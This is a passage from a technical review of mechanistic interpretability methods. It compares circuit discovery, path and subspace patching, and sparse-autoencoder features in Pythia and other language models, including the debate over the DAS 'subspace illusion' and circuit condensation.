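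Extractions from smaller models agreed more closely. In Pythia-70M, 68–73% of edges appeared in all three extractions. Makou and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundant pathways for the search to choose between. However, because of memory limits, ACDC used 256 prompts to search the smallest model and only 64 to search the largest, which could have made the larger models' circuits less stable. On a second task, which used the same number of prompts for every model, repeating the search changed the circuit in all five models.

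Comparisons between two models need this kind of baseline. An overlap of 0.37 between circuits from two versions of Pythia-1.4B would be little evidence of a difference, because comparing one version with itself would give nearly the same result. Owusu and colleagues' original and instruction-tuned models shared roughly two thirds of their edges, but without a baseline we can't say whether that is a lot or a little.

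### Does a circuit for rare words work on common ones?

A transfer test measures whether the structural differences matter. Makou and colleagues first took the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They then added further edges from one band's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the same band.

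An efficiency of 1 means the added edges help every band equally. If they computed something needed only for rare words, the efficiency would be close to 0. The table includes the control condition as a fifth band.

| Model | Accuracy of the core | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands | Transfer efficiency | Accuracy of the full circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% | 0.417 |
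| Pythia-160M | 0.618 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% | 0.922 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.514 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% | 0.964 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% | 0.931 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.124 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% | 0.879 |

The same number of random edges added only 0.01 to 0.03.

The test seems to have added every edge outside the core, including those that two, three or four bands share, although the paper describes the added edges as those found in a single band. In every model, the core's accuracy plus the gain on the same band equals the full circuit's accuracy, to within rounding, yet the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one band contribute almost nothing. If the test did add every edge outside the core, it shows that whole circuits work well on other bands, which is useful evidence, but it does not isolate the edges that look specialised.

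Transfer efficiency also depends on how badly the core does by itself. In both Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B, the added edges help their own band by 0.023 more than they help the others. That difference is 19% of the gain in Pythia-70M (0.122) but only 3% of the gain in Pythia-1.4B (0.756), so their transfer efficiencies are 81% and 97%. The higher figure doesn't mean that the larger model's circuits are less specialised.

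The core may be small because it excludes any edge that even one search misses. When Makou and colleagues instead kept edges found in at least three of the five conditions, they recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit in the four larger models. The sets of majority-shared edges still varied somewhat between bands, with an overlap of 0.656 in Pythia-1.4B.

The core also contains the heads expected to do the copying. Researchers have known since 2022 that transformers copy repeated sequences with two kinds of head. A previous-token head records at each position which word came just before it. An induction head uses that record to find where the current word appeared earlier, and copies the word that followed. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belong to the universal core. The edges found in only one band come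 disproportionately from heads that attend to the start of the prompt or spread their attention widely. In an EAP-IG ranking of all the edges, most of these single-band edges fell below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size. Small changes in the prompts could easily have decided whether ACDC kept them.

Averaging over bands hides one larger difference, which shows that the circuits in Pythia-1.4B are not fully interchangeable. Circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% right on the two more common bands, slightly more than the 90.7% that the common-word circuits averaged on their own bands. But the common-word circuits got only 71.7% right on the rarer words, where the rare-word circuits averaged 82.9%.

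Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, since the larger rare-word circuits contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Their second task, in which the model has to choose "is" or "are" when a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb, supports this. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. So the smaller copying circuits probably leave out connections that matter more for rare words, which would explain the asymmetry without a different method of copying.

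### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which edges the researcher leaves intact. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean activations. In source-level evaluation, if a component is the source of at least one selected edge, all its outgoing edges carry clean activations, even those the search did not select.

In a simple example, a graph has three nodes: head A, head B and the output. Head A directly adds 1 to the right answer's lead. It also sends a signal to head B, which adds 2 if the signal arrives and nothing otherwise. In the full model, the lead is therefore 3.

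| Edges in the circuit | Lead, edge-level | Lead, source-level |
|---|---|---|
| A → output, B → output | 1 | 3 |
| A → B, B → output | 2 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

The circuit in the top row is missing the connection from A to B. Edge-level evaluation corrupts that connection, so B receives no signal and adds nothing. Source-level evaluation restores it because A is the source of another selected edge. The two incomplete circuits overlap by only 0.33 and perform differently, but both look perfect at source level.

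Makou and colleagues evaluated the universal core at both edge level and source level. Its accuracy rose from 0.295 at edge level to 0.513 at source level in Pythia-70M, and from 0.124 to 0.974 in Pythia-1.4B. The core is deliberately incomplete, however, and the full circuits of the four larger models already score between 0.88 and 0.96 at edge level, so source-level evaluation could raise their scores by at most 0.12.

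Source-level evaluation is a valid test of whether components are enough to do the task when all their outgoing connections are intact. The core's score of 0.974 means that its components are enough under that condition, but its edge-level score of 0.124 means that the connections in the core are not enough. When Prakash and colleagues ran the same 72 heads in four models, they also left all the connections between those heads intact. Their test could show that the same heads were enough in each model, but not that the heads relied on the same connections.

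### How much specialisation could remain?

In the transfer test, circuits had a small advantage on the band where the search found them. This advantage ranged from 0.016 to 0.029 accuracy points and was statistically significant in all five models. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so the observed effects are close to the smallest it could reliably detect. Makou and colleagues call these detection limits nominal because the 15 comparisons for each model share circuits and data and so aren't independent.

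The researchers attribute the advantage to the method of corruption. The main experiment used resampling, in which edges outside the circuit carry activations from a corrupted prompt. They repeated the test with zeros in place of those activations (zero ablation) and again with each activation's average over corrupted prompts (mean ablation).

| Model | Zero, same band | Zero, other bands | Mean, same band | Mean, other bands |
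|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | −0.115 | −0.127 | 0.115 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.401 | 0.386 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.361 | 0.293 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.427 | 0.358 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.141 | 0.093 |

Each number is the gain in accuracy from adding the edges to the core.

With zero ablation, the advantage nearly disappears, but the circuits in the three largest models also got almost every prompt wrong, so their accuracy was too low to reveal an advantage. In Pythia-70M, adding the edges made performance worse. Only Pythia-160M gives a meaningful comparison, and it shows equal gains.

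Mean ablation keeps more of the behaviour, and its results suggest the opposite. The advantage in the three largest models is 0.068, 0.069 and 0.048, compared with 0.016, 0.028 and 0.023 under resampling. The mean-ablation estimates are not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.093), but they are larger and more uncertain, so they are not evidence that the effect has gone. The core also fails almost completely in these models under mean ablation, so the gains over the core are close to the accuracy of the whole circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit from another band therefore gets about two thirds as many prompts right as the band's own circuit.

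The researchers analysed a fifth band of even rarer words separately because they couldn't match its word lengths, and the result was similar. With this band included, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three samples in every model.

Showing that the advantage depends on the corruption method requires a direct comparison of the methods. Makou and colleagues made one only for the "is" or "are" task, where the advantage was 0.002 to 0.019 and significant only in Pythia-410M. It was not significant in any model under zero or mean ablation, but the difference between the methods was not significant either. They accept that this doesn't establish that the advantage on that task is an artefact of the corruption method, and the same caution should apply to the copying task.

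An advantage of two or three points is too small to suggest that the models have separate mechanisms for copying rare and common words. The transfer test would have detected a difference as large as separate mechanisms, and it did detect one that large when the researchers planted it in small models. But the three kinds of difference between the invented name-copying models each changed overall accuracy by only about 3.5 points, so a transfer test with a detection limit of 1 to 3 points cannot rule out subtle differences in general.

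Another test gives less evidence about mechanism than it seems to. The researchers ran a prompt from one band and replaced the residual stream at its final position with the stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps between prompts in the same band gave almost the same result. But the researchers used the layer where the replacement worked best, which was the last layer in three models and the third from last in the other two. The stream already contains the answer by then, as it does in a late patch from Goat into Llama.

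Word frequency does affect the computation in at least one way. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion to logits after every layer, which shows the layer at which a prediction settles. Predictions of rare words settled later in all five models, and the delay grew from about 6% of the model's depth in Pythia-70M to about 29% in Pythia-1.4B. Makou and colleagues don't know why. One possibility is that the same heads promote rare words less strongly in the middle layers, a difference in weighting that the overlap between lists of edges would not show.

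The circuits also have only one entry for each edge, covering every position in the prompt, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still seem to share it. When the researchers used EAP-IG to estimate how much each shared edge mattered at each position, they found a small but consistent difference between bands. They did not rerun the transfer test with edges selected separately at each position, or test whether different features inside a component handle rare and common words. Their conclusion that there is "no reliable evidence" of different computation therefore applies only to connections between whole components.

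### Why several circuits can be valid

A different 2025 study led by Méloux, which Makou and colleagues summarise, looked at MLPs that were trained on logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to check every possible explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm could also match a network's internal states when the researchers intervened on those states. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

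For example, a network can compute "exactly one of two inputs is true" as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". If the network has units for both methods, a search could find either set. The two circuits might share no hidden units, and each would give the correct output for every input.

In that example, the network contains two mechanisms, and the search finds one of them. Low overlap can also occur because the search is unstable, or because one mechanism has several small subgraphs that can each reproduce it. Makou and colleagues have direct evidence for these last two causes in Pythia. They say their results are also consistent with independent pathways, but that confirming this would require removing several circuits together.

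### Circuits that shrink when the behaviour doesn't change

Training can also change the size of a circuit deliberately. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trains a model so that fewer edges are enough for one behaviour. The method starts with every edge and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Remove the weakest, starting with 30% of them.
3. Train a LoRA adapter so that the reduced circuit gives the same predictions as the original model.
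4. Keep the change only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

The accuracy check covers both the reduced circuit and the whole retrained model with all its edges restored, and the perplexity check covers the whole retrained model. The original and retrained models therefore behave similarly, and their median difference in accuracy on the task is zero. Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in each of eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the retrained model's circuit had fewer edges than the circuit of comparable accuracy that EAP-IG found in the original. The original's circuit was 8.1 times as large on average, and 316 times as large in the most extreme run.

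A better search doesn't explain most of this reduction, since the same procedure gave a larger circuit without retraining than with it in 29 of the 32 combinations. The reduction also varied by behaviour, with circuits for name-copying and repeating a sequence becoming about 18 times more compact on average, compared with 5.1 times for subject–verb agreement and 2.7 times for completing Python documentation. In two cases, retraining produced a larger circuit than EAP-IG had found. One was for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, with 453 edges instead of 240.

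So the number of edges needed for a behaviour can change greatly while the behaviour stays nearly the same. The behaviour doesn't match exactly, because the method tolerates small losses and the circuits' predictions still differ somewhat from the original model's. The original models may also contain smaller circuits that no search has found. Senthil Kumar could check every subset of edges for only 19 of the condensed circuits, and eight of those still contained unnecessary edges.

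It is less clear whether the retrained models use the same mechanism. For name-copying, earlier research has documented what many of the heads do. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 with documented roles, while an equally accurate circuit from the original model has 61, 25 with documented roles. Senthil Kumar describes the condensed version as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it. Retraining may have strengthened the remaining connections so that the others were no longer needed, which would be a weighting difference. It may also have moved some of the computation inside the remaining components. Counting edges can't distinguish between these possibilities.

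An increase in the number of heads is weak evidence by itself that fine-tuning built something new. Prakash and colleagues' circuit for Goat has more than twice as many heads as their circuit for Llama, but retraining can change a circuit's size even more than that without adding any ability.

### High overlap between unrelated tasks

High overlap isn't reliable evidence of shared computation either. In the experiment where they found component circuits too coarse and neuron circuits too fine, Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, name-copying and science questions. With EAP-IG, component circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, whereas two random sets containing a tenth of the components each would overlap by about 0.05.

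They also found circuits for the same tasks with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in the attribution score with a signal that spreads the output's score back through the layers. For a single task, the overlap between the two methods' circuits was only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. By overlap alone, EAP-IG's circuit for addition would seem to have more in common with its circuit for name-copying than with relevance patching's circuit for addition.

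Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, they make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. Seventeen components appeared in all six of this model's EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The other three were attention heads. One mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, and two attended to relevant words in every task. The shared components seem to do general work that many tasks need. A component can also carry different signals for different tasks, as the name-copying head in GPT-2 small receives different signals for the two name orders.

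Earlier studies often took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani cite one that found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's name-copying circuit were also in its circuit for a task about coloured objects. The two tasks may well share steps, since both involve picking an item from the prompt and copying it. But such a comparison needs an unrelated task as a control, to show how much circuits overlap without a common algorithm.

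For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani also split the components into those in both circuits and those in only one. They counted a component as part of a task's circuit only if it appeared in the circuit for every prompt of that task. They then removed each set separately. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found in only one task's circuit usually damaged the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, because removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. Two circuits can therefore overlap heavily even when one task depends strongly on a small set of components that they don't share.

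Zeroing an MLP layer could damage almost any behaviour, which would make circuits look less specific than they are. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with average activations instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

Although the tasks used many of the same MLP layers, their neuron circuits had almost no overlap, except between two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's. For component circuits, the difference was 0.7 points.

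Two models could likewise have matching component circuits but rely on different neurons. But low overlap between their neuron circuits wouldn't prove that they compute the behaviour differently, because the important neurons also vary from prompt to prompt within one task. For name-copying, removing the neurons that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits didn't lower accuracy.

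## What do patching single connections and subspaces reveal?

Patching a single connection shows which route a signal takes through a model, and patching a subspace shows which signals inside an activation affect the output. Both methods can distinguish models that look the same when researchers patch whole components. But a subspace patch can also change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and researchers disagree about how to interpret such results.

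### Direct and indirect routes

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that component patching can fail to distinguish. In mediation, component A affects the output only through component B. In amplification, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and boosts or partly cancels it. In both cases, patching either component changes the output.

The effects can even match in size. In the two invented models below, A and B are attention heads, and the prompt also affects B and the output directly. Each number is an amount added to the logit difference.

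| Route or patch | First model (mediation) | Second model (amplification) |
|---|---|---|
| A → output | 0 | 1 |
| A → B → output | 2 | 1 |
| Words → B → output | 1 | 2 |
| Words → output | 1 | 0 |
| Patching the whole of A | 2 | 2 |
| Patching the whole of B | 3 | 3 |

Path patching distinguishes the two models by testing the direct route from A to the output. The researcher replaces A's contribution to the final sum with its corrupted value and holds B and every other later component at their clean activations. The logit difference stays the same in the first model and falls by 1 in the second. Testing the connection from A to B would be less informative, because both models have it and only its strength differs.

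Models can use different routes and still share a mechanism. In both models here, A's signal contributes 2 in total and the words contribute 2. If that holds for every prompt, the models combine the same quantities with the same strengths and differ only in the routes they use. Someone who compared lists of edges would still call the two circuits different.

Which connections a researcher finds also depends on whether patching restores or corrupts them. In another invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron brings the answer back. Corrupting connections shows that the answer also depends on a third, from the head to the neuron. So a circuit of two connections found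 by restoring in one model and a circuit of three found by corrupting in another could be the same circuit.

### One connection at different positions

Automated searches usually give each edge a single score for the whole prompt, then keep or remove it at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that result. First, an edge that adds 0.5 to the logit difference at one position and subtracts 0.5 at another would have a total score of zero, so the search would discard it. Second, an edge that adds 0.1 at each of ten positions would score 1.0 and rank above an edge that adds 0.6 at only one position, although its effect at any single position is smaller.

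Both errors are common. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the name-copying task with and without letting opposite effects at different positions cancel out. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied one ranking method to different sets of prompts. Ranking edges by their largest effect at any position, instead of their total effect, changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% for different prompts.

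Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position, as well as the links that attention makes between positions. A head compares a query from its own position with a key from each position it can attend to, then copies a value from the positions that match. PEAP changes one query, key or value at a time, recalculates the head's output, and uses the gradient to estimate the effect on the answer. It can therefore distinguish a change in where a head attends from a change in what it copies, which ACC++ doesn't trace.

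Averaging over prompts is harder when each position has its own score, because the fifth word of one prompt may have a different role from the fifth word of another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans. In the year-completion task, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled as the subject. A language model can write the schema, and when it was also given the tokens that most influenced the answer, its schemas worked about as well as human ones. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-specific circuits needed far fewer edges than ordinary circuits to match the full model's predictions.

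Some scores still cancel because the method sums them within each span and averages them over prompts. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt. A schema that labelled the names by role would therefore need separate circuits for prompts where the right name comes first and prompts where it comes second.

The choice of schema could also bias a comparison between models. The human schema for the name-copying task was designed for GPT-2 small. In Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas gave slightly more faithful circuits, perhaps because different spans matter in that model. If researchers used GPT-2's schema for both models, Llama's circuit could look larger or less faithful than it is.

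In Makou and colleagues' word-copying circuits, 64–74% of the estimated effect was at the position where the model predicts the next word. A single score for each edge mostly reflects that position, so a difference earlier in the prompt would barely change the score.

### Swapping one direction

In subspace patching with a single direction v of length 1,

patched activation = a + [(s − a) · v] v,

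where a is the activation in the run being changed and s is the activation in the run that supplies the replacement. The patch copies the amount of s that lies along v and leaves the rest of a unchanged.

The useful directions rarely line up with individual neurons, so researchers often have to learn them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this in four steps.

1. Choose a quantity that the model might compute, such as whether the repeated name came first or second.
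2. Rotate the activations into new coordinates, and swap one or a few of these coordinates between two prompts.
3. Compare the output with the answer the model should give if the swap had changed only that quantity. Use gradient descent to improve the rotation, leaving the model's own weights alone.
4. Test the final rotation on new prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

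Name order is a good test because earlier research had found where GPT-2 small uses it. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to attend to the other name. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8. On prompts with new names and wordings, swapping this direction changed the answer to the other name 74.8% of the time, compared with 54.8% for swapping the whole residual stream at that position.

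Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, found a direction with a similar accuracy, about 70%. When they trained a direction in each head of layer 8 separately, the accuracy was 0% for every head. The two heads that earlier research identified as most important together reached less than 20%. Name order therefore seems to be spread over several heads, although a head can carry part of the signal and still score 0% if it never changes the answer by itself.

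DAS is useful for comparing models because researchers can train a separate rotation in each one, so two models can pass the same test even if their residual streams use different directions. If both pass, they probably both represent name order, but they may have computed it differently or may give it different weight later. Researchers who rely on interchange accuracy also assume that different quantities occupy separate parts of the activations, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) warns that this may not be true of real networks.

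### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda's main finding is that DAS can succeed with a direction the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on name order, but no later part of the model reads it. Later parts do read the second, but it is always 0. The activation is therefore (−1, 0) for one name order and (1, 0) for the other, and neither affects the output.

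Patching from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, gives (0, 1). The two activations differ by (2, 0), whose component along v is √2, so the patch adds √2v = (1, 1) to (−1, 0).

| Part patched | Resulting activation | Value that later parts read |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

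Only the diagonal patch changes the output. The prompts differ in the unread coordinate, and the patch transfers that difference to a coordinate that was 0 in both runs. The output then changes as if the model had been using name order here.

This effect can easily arise in an MLP layer. The MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space can't affect the output. Earlier research had found that this layer contributes little to name-copying, but DAS still found a direction in it that seemed to carry name order. Makelov and colleagues compared this direction with the one in the residual stream.

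| Part patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |

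A fall of 100% would eliminate the correct name's average lead. The readable part of a direction is what remains after removing anything that doesn't affect the next step, which is the three main name-copying heads for the residual stream and the matrix that produces the layer's output for the MLP layer. When reduced to its readable part, the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect, while the MLP direction loses most of it.

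Real signals that oppose each other can produce a similar pattern, as in the earlier head whose two signals partly cancelled. In the two-coordinate example, patching along the other diagonal gives (0, −1), so someone could describe the activation as containing two signals that cancel exactly.

Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible but consider it unlikely. They argue that a misleading direction should exist in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and that so many layers are unlikely to contain signals that cancel exactly. When they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is hard to explain if the direction reflects something the layer learned.

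### The reply and the safeguards

Wu and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, regard these effects as a reflection of how a network spreads information over many directions, and they reject the word "illusion". A real signal can lie partly along directions that later weights filter out, so a direction isn't necessarily misleading even if much of it is filtered out.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the signal, but when Wu and colleagues removed the unread part of the third value's direction, only 20% of the patch's effect remained, so the test would reject the real signal.

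The 20% figure depends on using the shortened vector that remains after the removal. Rescaling that vector to length 1, as the patching formula requires, restores the full effect, but it does the same for this network's misleading direction, which combines the first two values. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the real one. Either way, removing the unread part doesn't identify the misleading direction here, though it does in the two-coordinate example, so the test is useful evidence but not conclusive on its own.

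Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they take to mean that DAS found nothing. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half while the model's preference for the right name drops only from 50.5% to 50.25%. In this experiment, though, the right name led by about 3.5 logits on average, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits. A few components with effects of that size could together change the answer.

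Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only inserts the other answer would pass this test.

Despite the disagreement, both groups found a strong name-order signal in the residual stream and almost none in MLP layer 8. Their papers suggest several safeguards for anyone using DAS to compare models:

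- Search the residual stream where possible, because all the information that earlier layers pass on at that position goes through it.
- Train on many prompts and test on different ones.
- Patch the whole component and the readable part as well as the learned direction.
- Check which components write to the direction and which ones read it.
- Repeat a search inside an MLP layer with random weights.

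Makelov and colleagues ran the fourth check on their residual-stream direction. The heads known to signal name order write to this direction, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most changes where the name-copying heads attend. For random directions, the similarity would be about 0.03.

### Swapping groups of heads

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses both heads and subspaces to compare two circuits within CodeLlama-13B, a Llama model trained further on code. The prompts first describe the contents of seven boxes, then change those contents with instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". One circuit retrieves objects from the description, and the other retrieves objects that an instruction added.

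Path patching found the four groups of heads that Tang and colleagues expected from the 2024 comparison of Llama and its fine-tuned versions. The two circuits shared some value fetchers and position transmitters but very few position detectors and structure readers. Comparing heads would suggest that the circuits differ mainly in their early steps.

The researchers tested what each group of heads does by exchanging one group at a time between the two circuits. For example, they ran the description circuit with its structure readers replaced by those from the other circuit, and set every head outside this combination to its average output. They measured accuracy as how often the described object was among the two most likely next words. Accuracy was highest after exchanging the structure readers, although the two circuits shared few of these heads. Tang and colleagues conclude that both sets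 of structure readers link objects to box labels.

The structure readers are also the smallest group in the description circuit, with 10 of its 106 heads, so exchanging them changes less of that circuit than exchanging another group would. A successful exchange is convincing evidence of shared function only if removing the group without a replacement clearly lowers accuracy. In Gemma-2-2B, exchanging any group except the position detectors preserved much of the performance. The position detectors seemed to favour either described objects or added ones, so they are the group most likely to differ in function between the two circuits.

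Tang and colleagues next compared the signals that pass between groups. They found that the residual stream at the last word carried position, using the same kind of swap between prompts as Prakash and colleagues. They then searched for a small subspace with the same effect as the whole stream, once for described objects and once for added ones. Each subspace worked about as well for the other kind of object, and the two overlapped heavily in layers 15–25. This is good evidence that both circuits send position in the same form, even though different early heads supply it.

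For this search, they first found the main directions along which real activations vary, then learned which of these to keep, rather than using DAS. In the two-coordinate example, this restriction would let the search keep either coordinate or both, but not the diagonal that causes the illusion. Real activations are less tidy, so one of the main directions could still mix information that the model uses with information it doesn't.

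Exchanging one group at a time would also help compare two models. When Prakash and colleagues ran Llama's 72 heads in Goat, accuracy was 0.09 below Goat's full performance. Replacing each group in turn with the matching group from Goat's own circuit would show which step accounts for most of that gap.

### Separating the three kinds of difference

Researchers can apply these methods to the name-copying models from the start of this report, which use two signals: whether a name is repeated and whether it is the subject. The table shows how far the lead of "Mary" falls when they remove one signal or both.

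| Model | Remove repetition | Remove subject | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weighting difference | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Context-dependent difference, ordinary prompt | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Context-dependent difference, long aside | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanism difference | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If one head carries both signals, patching the whole head measures only their combined effect (the last column), where the reference and the model with a different mechanism both score 3. Subspace patching also measures each signal's effect separately. In the reference, the separate effects add up to the combined effect, while in the other model, removing either signal has the full effect because that model needs both.

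Path patching gives the same information if the two signals travel along different connections. If they share a connection, path patching can't separate them, but it can still detect a weighting difference from the size of the combined effect. Position-specific edges help most with the context-dependent difference, because they can show where in the prompt the repetition signal is missing. Researchers still need to separately score prompts that contain a long aside.

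Small weighting differences are hardest to establish with DAS, because the size of an effect also depends on how well the search worked. If the learned direction captures all of the repetition signal in one model but only three quarters of it in the other, the effects will be 2 and 1.5 even if the models are identical. Researchers can check for this by repeating the search from several random starting points in each model and comparing the gap between the models with the variation between searches.

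## What do learned features reveal, and what errors do they add?

Learned features can reveal differences that nobody thought to look for between two models, and they can separate signals that share a head, a neuron or a connection. But the training procedure introduces errors. It can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model, it leaves part of every activation unexplained, and it produces somewhat different features on each run.

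### Why one part carries several properties

A model can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose an activation has only two entries, and the model uses three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

- (1, 0) for a repeated name
- (−0.5, 0.87) for the subject of a clause
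- (−0.5, −0.87) for a place.

If the activation is (1, 0), the reading is 1 along the first direction and −0.5 along each of the others. An MLP layer can turn negative readings into zero, so the properties don't interfere if they occur one at a time. When a name is both repeated and the subject, both readings fall to 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for properties that rarely occur together.

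The first entry of this activation changes with all three properties, so it has no single meaning. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as one reason neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated properties.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a sparse dictionary that tries to recover the separate directions. It rewrites an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε(x).

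Each v is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's activation (how strongly it is present), b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the dictionary does not explain. An encoder calculates the f values from x. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make ε(x) small while keeping nearly all the f values at zero. Some SAEs encourage these zeros with a penalty on the f values, while a TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. The public TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M have 32,768 features for a residual stream of 512 entries, and they use at most 16 features at each position.

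Training produces a direction for each feature but no description of what it represents, so a person or a language model has to write one from the text where the feature is active, as with the signals that ACC++ finds.

### From features to a circuit

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied SAEs throughout Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The paper treated each feature and each SAE's reconstruction error as a node in the model's graph. It used integrated gradients to estimate each node's effect on the output, kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold, and did the same for the links between nodes. The task was subject–verb agreement, including sentences where a relative clause separates the subject from the verb ("The girl that the teacher sees has").

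Around 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, and around 500 explained most of Gemma's. These counts exclude the first third of the circuit, where nodes tend to respond to particular words. For the relative-clause sentences, Marks and colleagues chose thresholds that gave circuits small enough to read, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both models detect whether the subject is singular or plural, then carry this information past the clause using features that mark its boundaries. Gemma also has features that track a noun phrase's grammatical number at every word until the phrase ends.

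A comparison of heads and MLP layers would not have described that difference. However, each of the readable circuits has a faithfulness of only 0.21. Pythia might have similar tracking features that fell below the threshold or that its dictionary never learned.

Ameisen and colleagues use a related kind of dictionary, called a transcoder. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder rebuilds an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, with features taking the place of neurons. For one prompt at a time, Ameisen and colleagues then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the remainders and the possible next tokens. They hold the attention weights and layer normalisation at their values from the original run, which makes every link between two features linear:

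link strength = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target.

The weight is the sum of the effects along every path from the source to the target through attention heads and the residual stream. A source with an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.8 contributes 1.2 to the target's input, and the target becomes active if its total input is high enough. These graphs predict the effects of interventions fairly well. The estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first.

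Because attention is fixed, the graph can't explain why a head attended where it did. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reads "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show how the model found that word, presumably by matching "Aunt". Two models that attend to the same word for different reasons could therefore have the same graph. ACC++, by contrast, explains attention but not what a head copies.

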